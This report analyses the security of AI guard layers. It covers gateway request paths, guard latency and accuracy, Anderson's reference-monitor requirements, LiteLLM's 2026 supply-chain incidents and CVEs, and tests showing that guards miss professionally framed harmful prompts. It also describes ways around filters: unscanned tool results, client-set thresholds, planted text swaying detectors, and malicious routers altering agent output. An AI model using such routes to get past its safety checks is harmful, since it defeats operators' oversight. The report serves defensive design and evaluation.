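# The security of AI guard layers: attack surface, single point of failure and bypass

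## How a guard layer works and what security requires of it

A guard layer is any component outside a large language model's (LLM's) own answer that checks requests or responses and can block or alter them. Companies that build on LLMs add one partly because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only some of the time. They may also need to enforce rules that have little to do with the model. A bank, for example, may want no card number to leave its network. For each request or response, the guard returns a verdict of allow, block or alter. An error is either a missed request, where the guard allows a harmful request or response, or a false block, where it stops a harmless one.

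The guard is itself software, and all the traffic it checks passes through it. It can contain bugs, crash or run slowly, and some clients may be able to bypass it. Whether it makes a system safer on balance depends on how it is built and where it is placed, as well as on how good its verdicts are.

Many operators run the guard as a filtering proxy, a separate server that traffic passes through between client and model. Often that server is also a gateway, a proxy that holds the keys to the model providers' services, routes requests, tracks costs and keeps logs, whether or not it filters traffic.

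### The path of one request

LiteLLM is a self-hosted gateway that gives applications one address for more than 100 model providers, and its documentation describes each stage a request passes through. Suppose an employee asks a question of a company chatbot behind such a gateway.

1. *Client.* The chatbot sends the gateway a list of messages: the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the employee's text, and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a web search. It attaches a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issued to this application.
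2. *Authentication.* The gateway looks the key up in a cache, or in its database if the cache has no copy, and checks the key's budget. It then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server, in the order that LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* lays out. These checks can refuse the request, but they do not edit its text.
3. *Input check.* The guard reads the messages and can block the request or rewrite it. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Guardrails* masks card numbers when the detector's confidence reaches 0.8 and email addresses when it reaches 0.6.
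4. *Model.* The gateway picks a deployment of the model, translates the request into the provider's format and sends it on. If the call fails, the gateway retries on another deployment in the same group, then falls back to another group. A guard that works on text has nothing new to read until the answer starts to arrive.
5. *Output check.* The guard reads the answer, often together with the conversation that led to it, and can withhold or redact it.
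6. *Reply and log.* LiteLLM returns the reply first and writes its spending records and logs afterwards, in the background, so that no database write keeps the employee waiting.

Operators can rearrange this path to save time. The most common change is to run the input check in parallel with the model call. Fiddler, a vendor of such checks, points out that the model's response time then hides the check's delay, but that the check can only accept or reject. It can no longer redact, because the original text has already gone to the model. This is a serious loss for a rule about card numbers, because the provider receives the number before the check finishes. The operator also pays for answers that users never see. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which documents one vendor's filter, a violation blocks the reply but does not cancel the model's run.

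Streaming creates a similar difficulty for output checks. Chatbots usually show an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, but an output check works best on the whole text. The gateway can hold the text back until the guard has checked it, which makes the user wait. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* also describes a check that runs at the end of the stream, for audit purposes only. This doesn't delay the first word, but the user has read the answer by the time the check runs. LiteLLM also has a mode that scans only logged traffic and records what it would have blocked. By the definition above, this mode is monitoring rather than a guard layer, because it can't block or alter anything.

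Other settings determine which text the guard reads. LiteLLM lets an operator exempt system messages or tool results from the check while the model still receives them. Exempting system messages prevents some false blocks, because some desktop clients send a long system message with every request, and a strict filter can block it even when the user's own words are harmless. Exempting tool results is riskier, because they can contain text from web pages and documents that outsiders wrote. An operator can also restrict a guard to streamed or unstreamed requests, which leaves the rest unscanned. Coverage also varies by product. According to LiteLLM, its connection to Lakera, a commercial filter, works on only one type of request address.

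### Three kinds of checker

Fixed rules compare text with patterns, such as a list of forbidden words, the format of a card number, or a table of commands that a program may run. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe, and returns little more than the label. A reasoning guard is a language model that reasons about the case before giving a verdict. All of these plug into the same proxy, and some also alter text. For example, one product in LiteLLM's list replaces personal data with realistic stand-ins before the text reaches the model, then restores the originals in the reply.

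Guards differ greatly in how much time they take. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for AI systems that control simulated robots, over whole episodes of harmless tasks. AgentSpec, which only matches strings and states, took practically no time. Guards that made one call to a fine-tuned model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode. Designs that leave part of the work to a general LLM took 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. The slowest of them, RoboSafe, reasons over every low-level action before the robot carries it out. Because RoboSafe is classed as rule-based in that comparison, the label is a poor guide to speed, which depends mainly on whether a language model has to run during the check.

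A language model can classify requests quickly because it has to write very little. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token (the unit of text that models process), allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. About 93% of what it reads is the same block of instructions every time, which reduces the computation needed. Its median time barely changed as traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a smaller design in which one model turns the text into a list of numbers in 35 milliseconds and a simple statistical classifier classifies the result in 2 or 3 more.

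A guard that reasons takes longer because it generates its reasoning as text before giving a verdict. ARBITER, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), generates one argument that the text is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them. On the same 500 prompts and the same type of processor, it took 0.664 seconds per example, about ten times as long as the 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning. A system that checks input and output in sequence incurs this delay twice.

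Designers have found two ways to shorten the wait for a verdict. The first is latent reasoning, which keeps the intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, which reaches its verdict 133 times faster than ARBITER on single examples and 23 times faster in batches of 50. If an auditor wants the reasons in words, the guard must reconstruct them, and it is then only 3.5 to 4.6 times faster. The second way, used in *Protect* (2025), is to send the verdict first and the explanation while the gateway acts. The explanation provides an audit record, but it cannot inform the verdict because it comes afterward.

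The table gives times per check, including several from *RealGuard* (2026). These times show only rough magnitudes. The LR-Guard paper warns that times from different studies can't be compared directly because hardware, batch size and settings differ.

| Guard | Method | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Simple classifier on a numerical summary of the text | 41 ms median; 326 ms at the 99th percentile | *Reflex-Guard* |
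| Single-token guard | Language model that outputs one token | 19–25 ms median; 57–61 ms at the 90th percentile | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Fine-tuned language model, short label | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Fine-tuned language model, about 54 tokens of output | 244 ms | *RealGuard* |
| RealGuard-8B | Latent reasoning | 57 ms | *RealGuard* |
| ARBITER | Written reasoning | 664 ms | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |

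A guard's accuracy does not rise in step with the time it takes. RealGuard's developers scored guards on harmful requests with the F1 measure, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale to 100. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 68.8, the much slower Roblox Guard scored 79.9, and RealGuard-8B scored 82.8 in about a quarter of Roblox Guard's time. The developers were evaluating their own product, and even its score leaves plenty of room for missed requests and false blocks.

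### Four places to put it

A guard can run as a library inside the application. This adds no server that might fail, but each development team has to install the library and keep it up to date. An application can also call an outside checking service from its own code, but developers can easily mistake a service that only detects violations for one that blocks them. Model Armor, Google Cloud's filtering service, only reports violations when called this way, so the request still goes through unless the developer has written code to block it.

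A separate proxy lets the operator set one policy for many applications without changing their code, but it can screen only the traffic that passes through it. Google also offers Model Armor as a proxy, inside an API gateway or attached to a load balancer (a server that spreads traffic over several machines), where it can screen traffic to models on other companies' clouds.

The model provider can run the filter inside its own service. The filter then checks every request to that service, whichever application sent it, but the customer has to accept the provider's limits. What a filter can catch therefore depends on where it runs. For example, Model Armor covers only text and unstreamed answers from Gemini models when it runs within Google's Gemini interface, but it also handles documents and images when called directly.

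A detector can also work inside the model. As a neural network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier can learn which patterns in them accompany harmful requests. This adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. But the detector needs access to the running model, so only the provider or a company that hosts the model itself can install one, not a customer who uses the model over the internet. The classifier is also specific to one model and generally needs retraining when that model changes.

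### Filtering and the gateway's other jobs

Filtering is one of a gateway's many jobs. LiteLLM also controls access through virtual keys, tracks spending, balances load between deployments, writes logs, provides a web administration page and connects models to outside tools. These functions share a server and often a database, so a fault in any of them can look to an outsider like a fault in the guard.

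Asking whether a failure would have happened with every filter switched off helps separate filter faults from other gateway faults. If a thief copies the provider keys from a gateway, the fault lies in storing many keys in one place, since a gateway that filtered nothing would have lost them too. If the gateway rejects a valid user because its key database is down, the fault lies in access control. If it refuses a harmless question, the fault lies in the filter. LiteLLM's own security incidents need to be sorted the same way before anyone counts them for or against guard layers.

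Filtering also adds exposure. Many of the products in LiteLLM's list are remote services. HiddenLayer's, for example, receives every request and response from the proxy. A company that installs such a filter gives another firm a copy of its conversations and depends on another service that can go down.

### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security had a standard for checking mechanisms about half a century before chatbots had filters. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach other people's data. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every use of data, programs or devices against a list of what each user may do. The monitor must always run, nobody may be able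 to tamper with it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be assured to be complete.

Anderson showed how an existing system, the HIS 635 computer, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and teams of testers had already broken into it.

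For a guard layer, *always invoked* means that every request and response reaches the checker, at every address and whether or not it is streamed. It also means that no client can make a direct call, a request that reaches the model without passing through the guard. Settings matter as much as network design. In LiteLLM, for example, an operator has to mark a guard as on by default for it to run on every request without clients asking for it. Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. By that reasoning, an operator who exempts system messages from the filter has to be able to vouch for everyone who can write one.

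*Tamper-proof* means that only the operator can change the guard's code, rules, thresholds or verdicts. LiteLLM's paid version lets a request include parameters for the guard, including its threshold. This may be convenient for a trusted developer, but it would let an untrusted client change how its own requests are checked. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account can also edit the guards through the administration page.

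The requirement that the mechanism be *small enough to verify* is the hardest to meet. An engineer can read a short list of rules and test it thoroughly, but nobody can do that with a classifier of eight billion parameters, because its possible inputs are all the texts anyone might write. Engineers can verify that the code around the classifier sends it every message and enforces its verdicts, but they can only check a sample of the verdicts themselves. Anderson saw the same limit in the "tiger teams" of his day, which tested systems by trying to break into them. A team that failed to get in had shown only that the system's security was unknown. The gateway's other jobs make verification harder, since their code runs in the same server as the code that has to be small.

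This standard is unfair to guards because a reference monitor answers an exact question, such as whether this user may open this file, while no list defines what is harmful. The difference suggests dividing the work. Some questions about a language model can be settled from a list, such as which tools it may use, and LiteLLM offers plain allow-and-deny rules for those. Such a check can come close to Anderson's standard, but a learned filter cannot, so an operator should rely on the filter to reduce the share of harmful requests that get through, not to stop them all.

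The standard is still current. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats the three requirements almost word for word in a control in its catalogue of security controls (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*). However, NIST does not include this control in any of its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for different levels of risk.

### Five terms

Anderson's concept assumes that the hardware works or tolerates faults, so it gives no guidance for when the guard is unavailable. We need a few more terms to describe that case and the ways to attack or bypass a guard.

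- *Attack surface*: all the points at which an outsider can send input to a system, take data from it or change it. NIST's *attack surface* entry has nearly the same wording. Example: when a provider does not accept image links, LiteLLM downloads the image itself, so the text of a request can make the server fetch a file.
- *Single point of failure*: a component whose failure alone stops the service or removes its protection. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, a definition from the storage industry's association, covers only the loss of service. Example: one proxy that carries all of a company's model traffic.
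- *Failing open*: letting traffic through unchecked when the guard gives no verdict. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the practice to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. Example: the filter times out and the gateway forwards the request anyway.
- *Failing closed*: stopping traffic when the guard gives no verdict. Example: the filter times out and the user gets an error message.
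- *Complete mediation*: the property that the check covers every access, with no route around it. Example: the model's server accepts connections only from the proxy, and the proxy checks every message.

Any guard layer raises three security questions. Can someone attack the guard itself, through its code or by provoking wrong verdicts? What happens to the service and its protection when the guard fails? Can clients bypass the guard?

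## Attack surface: code, credentials and logs in the proxy

An attacker who takes over a guard layer gains whatever that guard can read, change or unlock. This is the basis of an argument that adding a guard can leave a system less secure than it was before:

1. A guard reads all the untrusted text on its way to the model.
2. It often holds the provider keys and the logs as well.
3. It therefore adds attack surface.
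4. The risk it adds is greater than the risk it removes.

The first three steps describe a filter built into a gateway fairly well, but a standalone filter much less well. The fourth step is harder to judge because it compares two risks, and most of the public evidence covers only the first risk.

### What hostile text can do to a filter

A guard reads every request almost by definition, but the application and the model read the same text. The guard adds attack surface only where it does something with the text that no other part of the system does.

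Hostile text can cause a classifier to give a wrong verdict, but it's hard to see how text alone could make it run a program. The code around the classifier is more exposed because it may unpack documents, decode images, follow links or load configuration files, and programmers have made serious mistakes in this kind of code for decades.

Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library of checks, had a flaw listed in 2024 as CVE-2024-45858 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The library passed part of a specification file to a function that runs text as program code, so a developer who loaded a hostile file ran the attacker's code with the application's privileges. An ordinary chat message could not trigger the flaw, because the attacker had to get a developer to load the file. Version 0.5.10 fixed it. The flaw was in the guard itself and did not involve a gateway.

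Attackers can also tamper with a guard before anyone installs it. In May 2026, in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, they published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, Mistral AI's client library and Guardrails AI. A guard that depends on fewer packages is less exposed to such attacks. LiteLLM, for example, was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads Mistral's package.

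### March 2026: a logging fault and a stolen token

LiteLLM's incidents in 2026 provide the most detailed public record of what can go wrong in a gateway. In the first, described in LiteLLM's incident report of 18 March, a custom guard could return the whole request as its result, which the proxy then logged. The request included its raw headers, which carry the caller's API key in plain text. Administrators could therefore read keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to a company's monitoring systems could read them in the traces sent there. LiteLLM listed the duration as unknown. The fault blocked no calls, so users had no symptom to report.

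The next incident began outside LiteLLM, with Trivy, an open-source scanner that software teams use to find security flaws in their own code. On 19 March attackers redirected the version labels of Trivy's add-on for automated builds to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they changed 75 of the 76 labels and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that most Python programmers install packages from, attributes the subsequent compromise of LiteLLM to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. The token allowed anyone who held it to publish under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM gives the same origin for the compromise, but only as its "understanding" of events.

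Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon after. Both carried malware that searched the machine for secrets and sent them to the attackers. OSV's formal advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists the targeted secrets as private keys for remote login, credentials for code repositories, databases and server clusters, and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A bug in the malware helped expose it. According to Snyk, each copy started a new Python process, which started another copy, until one engineer's machine ran out of memory and he traced the problem to the package.

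Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes. Daniel Hnyk's analysis, cited in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), found 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's account is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and can divide the time into 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and 1 hour 12 minutes after it.

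People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically. An operator who checked only the first 40 minutes of installation records could have missed an infection.

Download numbers are a poor measure of how many victims there were, because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day. In August the security firm CloudSEK (2026) identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines as potentially affected. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), these totals are not a victim count and come from a dataset of roughly 434,000 files that the attackers captured.

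Hudson Rock, another security firm, examined an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them, all taken from build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK's pipeline count is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that it may be a count of files, and one pipeline can produce many files. According to Cyber Security News, Hudson Rock said its material showed that secrets had leaked but did not prove a break-in at every company named.

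Much of this harm had little to do with gateways, because LiteLLM is also a library that programmers use inside their own applications, and the malware stole from any machine where it was installed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that operators who ran the proxy from the official container image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run) were not affected. On each machine, the malware could take only what the owner had stored there, although *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes the attacker's prize as "the keys to everything".

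### April and May 2026: flaws in the proxy

After the March attack, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit its proxy, and version 1.83.0 fixed several flaws. The most serious, CVE-2026-35030, let an outsider bypass authentication, but only if the operator had enabled an optional login method. Exploiting two others required a valid API key.

A worse flaw, CVE-2026-42208, came to light through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme. It was an SQL injection, which lets an attacker's text become part of a database command. The flaw was in the code that verifies API keys, which runs before the proxy knows who is calling, so an attacker needed no account. The exposed database could hold both virtual keys and provider keys. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7, released in April, as the first fixed version. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory reached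 a wide audience.

Version 1.83.7 was also the first stable release to fix CVE-2026-42271, which LiteLLM's own notice lists as CVE-2026-30623. This command injection flaw let a caller run commands on the server through the functions that add and test connections between models and outside tools. The fix limited these functions to administrators. LiteLLM stressed that a caller needed a valid key to exploit the flaw, but CVE-2026-42208 exposed keys in many of the same versions.

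Another flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could let outsiders use the proxy's management functions without a key when three conditions held. This threatens the guard as well as the stored keys, because an administrator can edit the filters. Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw, and later releases strengthened the fix. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more flaws and told users to patch immediately.

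Attackers were looking for proxies well before these flaws became public. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to observe attacks, recorded 80,469 sessions from two IP addresses in eleven days from 28 December 2025 (*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, 2026). The senders tried more than 70 model endpoints with harmless questions, apparently to find misconfigured proxies that would give them free use of commercial models. These numbers measure interest in proxies, not successful break-ins.

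This interest makes publishing a fix risky, because attackers can study the change and work out the flaw. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this faster. It plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately first and publish them once organisations have had time to upgrade. Organisations with early access could upgrade sooner, but everyone else would unknowingly run a flawed version for longer.

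### October 2026: an unrevoked key

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally committed a configuration file to a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. Jensen and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff never revoked the master key.

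On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code. The platform needed permission only to propose changes, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and had all the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to run automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM's release safeguards blocked the attacker's first attempt, which was to get a change to the release system approved in the ordinary way. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to ship fixes faster. The relaxed rule let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens to act as two of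 them.

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The infected container images, which carried general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", were available until 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Using containers had protected proxy operators in March, but this time the containers also carried the malware. Checking signatures would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the package.

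The malware also tried to read provider credentials from the proxy's database, and searched the machine for cloud logins and browser passwords. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* relays findings by the security firm Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense.

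LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had entered an exposed proxy through a recently patched flaw and taken GitHub tokens from its logs. Jensen and Wang later replaced this account with that of the unrevoked key. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM's first version also included the separate observation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the text of a response. If so, a proxy that records responses may be storing its users' credentials unintentionally.

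PyPI recommends waiting about three days before installing a new version. This would have kept both malicious releases out of most systems, because administrators removed the March and October packages from PyPI within three hours. But three days is too long to wait for an urgent fix when attackers need only 36 hours to exploit a flaw. PyPI therefore advises operators to combine the delay with a tool that finds known flaws and lets security fixes through at once.

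### Which faults belong to the filter

Most of this record could have happened to a gateway that filtered nothing. The table applies the test of switching every filter off.

| Incident in 2026 | Where the fault lay | What it exposed | Possible with every filter off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging fault, 18 March | Handling of a guard's result | Callers' API keys | No |
| Malicious packages, 24 March | Publishing token | Secrets on machines that installed them | Yes |
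| CVE-2026-42208 | Key verification | The proxy's database | Yes |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Connections to outside tools | Control of the server | Yes |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Access to management functions | The proxy's settings | Yes |
| Malicious release, 21 October | Unrevoked master key | Secrets on machines, provider keys in databases | Yes |

Only one of the six problems depended on a filter. A company that already runs a gateway to control spending or switch between providers would have faced the other five even without a guard. Defenders of guards can therefore fairly argue that LiteLLM's troubles mainly show the risks of storing keys and publishing software.

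The reply does not hold for a company that installs a gateway only to filter its traffic. Without the filter it would have no gateway, so the decision to filter brings all six risks. The same software can therefore add much more risk for this company than for one that already runs a gateway for other reasons.

One in six is also not a reliable rate. It covers one product in one year, and researchers may look harder at key handling because a flaw there is worth more. Even the logging fault was harmful mainly because the guard had access to API keys. A filter that received only the conversation text would have had no headers to return.

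### Intermediaries that alter traffic

When a company installs a proxy that alters text, for example to redact card numbers, it also gives the proxy the ability to rewrite an AI system's answers. An attacker who takes over the proxy gains that ability. This is most dangerous with agents, AI systems that act through tools, because an altered answer may contain a command that the agent then runs on the user's computer.

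Some intermediaries are malicious from the start. Third-party routers resell access to many models through one address, often cheaply, and they can see and change everything that passes through them. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. The researchers also planted decoy Amazon credentials in their traffic, and 17 routers accessed them.

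Nine routers out of 428 is about 2%. That rate is weak evidence about gateways that companies host themselves, or about established filter vendors, because the sample came from the cheap and informal end of the market. The experiment demonstrates that a client usually has no way to tell whether an intermediary has changed an answer. Web encryption protects the connections from client to router and from router to provider, but the router handles the text unencrypted. A provider could sign its answers so that clients could detect changes, but a filter that redacts text would also break the signature.

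### A precedent: scanning encrypted web traffic

HTTPS inspection is an older example of this trade-off. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which also hides the content from antivirus programs and company network scanners. To read it, these products end the browser's connection themselves and open a second one to the website. The user then depends on the product's encryption instead of the browser's.

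Durumeric, Ma, Springall and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how interception affected the security of connections. Each browser sets up encryption in a characteristic way, so they looked for connections that were labelled as coming from one browser but set up like something else. Products had intercepted 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, and 97% of those became less secure. For a group of popular shopping sites, the figures were 6.2% and 32%. At Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, products had intercepted 10.9% of US connections, and 54% of all the intercepted connections it handled became less secure.

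The main reason was poor maintenance. Many scanning products relied on outdated encryption, while browser makers update theirs constantly. Between 10 and 40% of the intercepted connections offered forms of encryption that attackers already knew how to break. Some products also failed to check websites' certificates properly, so they could have accepted an impostor site. A few users of old browsers were better protected, because the product's encryption was stronger than their browser's.

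When an AI gateway sits between an application and a provider, its certificate checks and encryption software replace the application's own on the connection to the provider. If the operator updates the gateway late, every application behind it has weaker protection than it might have had connecting directly.

The precedent supports the claim that a security product adds attack surface, but not that the added risk outweighs the benefit. Durumeric and colleagues measured how secure connections were, not how much malware the scanners stopped, so a product could have weakened connections and still protected its users overall. The case for a guard has the same gap because its benefit depends on how much harm the blocked requests would have done, which few operators know.

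### Scattered keys and central patches

Without the gateway, each application needs its own keys in a configuration file or on a build machine. The March malware collected secrets from such places.

Centralising keys in a gateway can make thefts rarer but larger without changing the expected loss. Suppose twenty applications each hold a twentieth of a company's keys by value, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. The expected loss is 20 × 2% × 1/20, or 2% of the total value. A single gateway that holds all the keys and has the same 2% chance of theft gives the same expected loss. With the keys spread across applications, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, but each theft takes only a twentieth of the total value, whereas a theft from the gateway takes all of it.

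Centralising the keys therefore lowers the expected loss only if the gateway is harder to break into than the average application. A security team can watch one server more closely than twenty, but a server holding every key is worth far more effort to an attacker. The calculation also assumes that thefts from the twenty applications are independent, which may be wrong. If the applications all install the same compromised package, an attacker can steal all their keys at once, even though they are stored separately.

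A gateway also reduces the damage when a thief breaks into one application. Applications behind it need only virtual keys, which the operator can cap at a small budget and cancel without touching the provider accounts, so the thief gets one limited key. This works only if someone cancels the stolen key, and LiteLLM's own master key remained valid for months after staff had marked it for revocation.

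Central patching has a similar trade-off. When CVE-2026-42208 became public, a company with one proxy had to upgrade only one server, whereas a flaw in a shared library requires upgrading every application that includes it. Developers often manage such libraries loosely. Hnyk's analysis, which Willison relays, found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have excluded the malicious releases. But a central proxy also makes a bad release easier to spread, and an operator whose server fetched the image labelled "latest" during those hours on 21 October installed the malware for every application at once.

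Companies have reasons besides filtering to accept this risk. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, published after the October attack, still recommends a gateway to reroute traffic when a model provider fails. It adds that the gateway can itself be the source of a breach. A company that follows this advice has already accepted the gateway's risk for reliability, so only the risk that filtering adds should count against the filter.

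### Separating the filter from the keys

Much of the danger comes from keeping the filter and the provider keys in the same proxy. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. A filter only needs to read text to give a verdict, so it shouldn't have access to provider keys, the user database or logs of past conversations.

In an invented example, harmful requests would cost a company $400,000 a year without a guard, and a guard would prevent 60% of that, or $240,000. Theft of all the company's provider keys and logs would cost $5 million. The table compares three ways to add the guard.

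| Arrangement | Added chance of a break-in per year | Cost of a break-in | Added expected cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside a gateway the company already runs | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $190,000 |
| New gateway, installed only for its filter | 4% | $5 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Separate filter without keys or logs | 5% | $300,000 | $15,000 | $225,000 |

The separate filter is the most likely to be broken into here, but it adds the least expected cost because an intruder would find little in it. The $300,000 covers the conversations an intruder could read before anyone noticed and the harm from requests the filter then let through.

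The new gateway saves money only if its filter prevents more than half of the harm. If the filter prevents 45%, installing the gateway would lose the company $20,000 a year, and the argument against guards would be right. The separate filter would break even at less than 4%. These figures depend on the assumptions, and a company with little harmful traffic might find that no arrangement is worth the cost.

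With separation, the gateway removes the headers and sends the filter only the text it has to check. The filter runs on a separate machine or in a separate container, with no stored credentials and no internet access. It returns a short verdict in a fixed format, and the gateway rejects anything else. The gateway then adds the provider key and sends the request on. This setup would have prevented the logging fault of 18 March from exposing a key, because the filter would never have received one. Malware of the October kind could still run inside the filter, but it would have no credentials to steal and no way to send out what it read.

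Operators still have reasons to run the filter inside the gateway. LiteLLM's release notes for *v1.81.14* promote built-in filters that run on the gateway for their low delay and lack of extra cost. A separate filter adds a network call to every check and another server to maintain. For fixed rules, which finish almost instantly, that call could take longer than the check. A short list of rules also adds the least code to the gateway, so leaving it there may be reasonable. A large classifier brings in many more software packages and takes longer to run anyway, so separating it removes more risk and adds proportionally less delay.

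Filters that alter text are harder to confine. If the gateway accepts whatever text the filter sends back, an attacker who controls the filter can rewrite every request and response, just as a malicious router can. An operator can limit this by having the filter return only the positions of the characters to hide. The gateway masks those characters itself, so a compromised filter can hide text but cannot add commands.

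## Wrong verdicts that an outsider can provoke

A filter with flawless code and no keys to steal can still give wrong verdicts. It bases each verdict on text that outsiders write, so anyone who can supply some of that text can influence the result to some degree. This includes people who never send a request themselves but who write web pages that a chatbot looks up or files that a tool scans. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts the company found on its platform in March 2026 that contained text planted to sway its AI-based detection.

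A missed request helps someone who wants harmful output from the model, while a false block helps someone who wants to stop other people from using it, such as a competitor, a vandal, or a criminal whose malware an analyst is examining with AI. Researchers have studied misses far more than false blocks.

### Measuring what a guard misses

The usual test gives a guard a set of labelled prompts and counts how many verdicts match the labels. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%. It stopped 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B allowed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but stopped only 21.8% of the harmful ones.

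Most of the prompts came from published collections, which the guards' developers may have used in training. Young therefore wrote 145 new ones, many of which place a harmful aim in a professional setting. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new set's margin of error, about 8 percentage points, is much too small to explain the drop. All nine guards in this comparison did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points.

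The drop may have several causes. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts but could not prove it, and the new prompts may be harder. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). A trainee in a security team might ask this, and many operators would want their guard to allow it.

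Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. This could favour guards that block too much. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would score 93%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B lost the least accuracy, dropping from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it failed to allow about a third of the harmless prompts.

Granite Guardian 3.2-5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% and 13.6% of cases, and sometimes wrote the harmful content. A gateway that accepts only a fixed verdict format would discard these answers, but it would still need a rule for requests without a verdict. The wording of the instructions also affected some guards' scores. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored between 48.6% and 69.3% depending on which of seven templates Young used.

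Overall accuracy therefore poorly predicts a guard's performance on a particular company's traffic. It is more useful to measure each type of error separately, on each type of text the guard will read. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports misses and false alarms separately for short inputs, multi-turn conversations and long inputs.

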